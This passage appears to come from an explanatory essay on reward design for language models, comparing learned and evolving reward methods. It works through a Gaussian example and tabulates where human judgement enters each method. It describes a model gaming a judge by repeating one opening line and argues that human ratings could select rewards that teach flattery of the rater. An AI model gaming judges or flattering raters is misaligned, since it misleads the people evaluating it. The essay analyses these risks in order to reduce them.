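EvoRS revises the whole scoring system because a better criterion may not be enough. If a report contains invented statistics, adding a criterion about evidence may barely lower its average score, while a separate penalty can lower it a lot. Every five training steps, a language model diagnoses problems and proposes several changes. EvoRS tests each change on the same recent responses and picks the one that best corrects the faulty scores without disturbing the good ones. All three language-model judges gave the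 resulting models the highest scores in both writing and roleplay. However, the language model's diagnosis determines which scores count as faulty, so errors it fails to recognise can persist.

A judge that sees one output at a time may miss repetition across outputs, and agreement between judges wouldn't necessarily reveal this blind spot. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a model achieved high ratings while 94% of its outputs opened with the same line, which a person who read twenty of them would notice immediately.

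### Likelihood of good examples

A designer who can't define what makes a report good may still be able to collect good examples. *From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses such examples to set the objective of the outer loop. The inner loop trains a model on a learned reward, and the outer loop adjusts that reward to maximise the probability that the trained model assigns to the examples.

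They solve a simple case exactly. Suppose the examples y are numbers from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The model's output ŷ earns a reward of −u(ŷ − y)², where u is the parameter to learn, and an entropy bonus with weight λ favours varied outputs. The best policy for the inner loop is then a normal distribution with mean μ and variance λ/(2u). It gives the examples the highest probability when its variance is σ², so the best reward has

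u = λ/(2σ²)

With λ = 1 and σ² = 4, u should be 1/8. If u were 1, the model's variance would be only 0.5, making it far too confident. In effect, the outer loop has learned to penalise errors less when the examples vary more.

Benechehab and colleagues then tried a learned reward on a harder task, predicting the next state of the simulated HalfCheetah runner. The learned reward reduced squared error by about half to two thirds on the three datasets compared with ordinary training on likelihood. But ordinary training achieved much better likelihood, even though the outer loop was meant to maximise it. This is the familiar difficulty with premise 2, that a designer who can train directly on the success measure often should. Benechehab and colleagues have not yet tried the method on language models, which they leave to future work.

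Likelihood is a fixed test, but it measures only resemblance to the examples. An unusually good report may look nothing like them and so get a low score. The problem is worse for choosing research questions, because the questions that turn out to matter most are often unlike earlier ones.

### Where human judgement returns

Ferreira hoped to rely less on human judgement, but in all but one of these approaches it comes back at the upper level or in the final test:

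| Approach | What changes during training | Where people's judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Silver and Sutton | How the reward combines measurements | The user's satisfaction |
| Xu and colleagues | The weight of each objective | Reward models, some of them fitted to human preferences |
| Kim and colleagues | The judge's rubric | Not directly for essays, which GPT-4o compares |
| Shao and colleagues | The criteria for each question | Benchmark rubrics that people wrote or checked |
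| Benechehab and colleagues | The penalty for errors | The choice of examples |

The exception isn't much of an escape, since GPT-4o learned its taste in essays largely from human writing and ratings.

This could still improve on ordinary preference training. At the upper level, people can judge what an agent achieves and respond to things that no score captures, as when they preferred Eureka's slower simulated runner. They would also spot a title-only essay at once. Because the agent never trains on individual ratings, it has less chance to learn each rater's quirks.

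The saving in human effort is less certain. Rating eight responses to each of DR Tulu's roughly 9,000 training questions would take about 72,000 judgements, whereas an outer loop that tested a few agents on a few hundred reports would need far fewer. But human ratings are noisy, and the previous section's search over 128 rewards would usually miss the one better reward even with 25,600 pass-or-fail judgements. A preference model also saves effort, because people label some examples once and the model rates everything afterwards.

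The strongest argument against using human ratings at the upper level is that this selects for rewards that teach the agent to influence its rater. A reward that teaches tactful flattery could easily be selected, even if the agent never sees its ratings. Silver and Sutton's agent would have more opportunity than most to influence its rater, since it would talk to that person every day, perhaps for years. If the person came to rely on the agent's advice, they would no longer be judging that advice independently.

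Designers can reduce this risk by having people who have never dealt with the agent rate its reports, without knowing which reward trained it. They could rate the reports again after someone has used them to make a decision. If the early and late ratings favoured different rewards, the early ones would be a poor measure of success. This process makes it harder for the agent to gain high ratings through persuasion, but a misleading report can still fool the raters.

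Judging by consequences can also be slow. A reader can say within weeks whether a report was useful, but it may take five years to learn whether a research question was worth asking. DERL's longest search had 16 rounds, which would take 80 years at five years a round. A practical search would have to rely on predictions by experts or a critic model about which questions will prove valuable, so the top level of the system would again depend on prejudgement.
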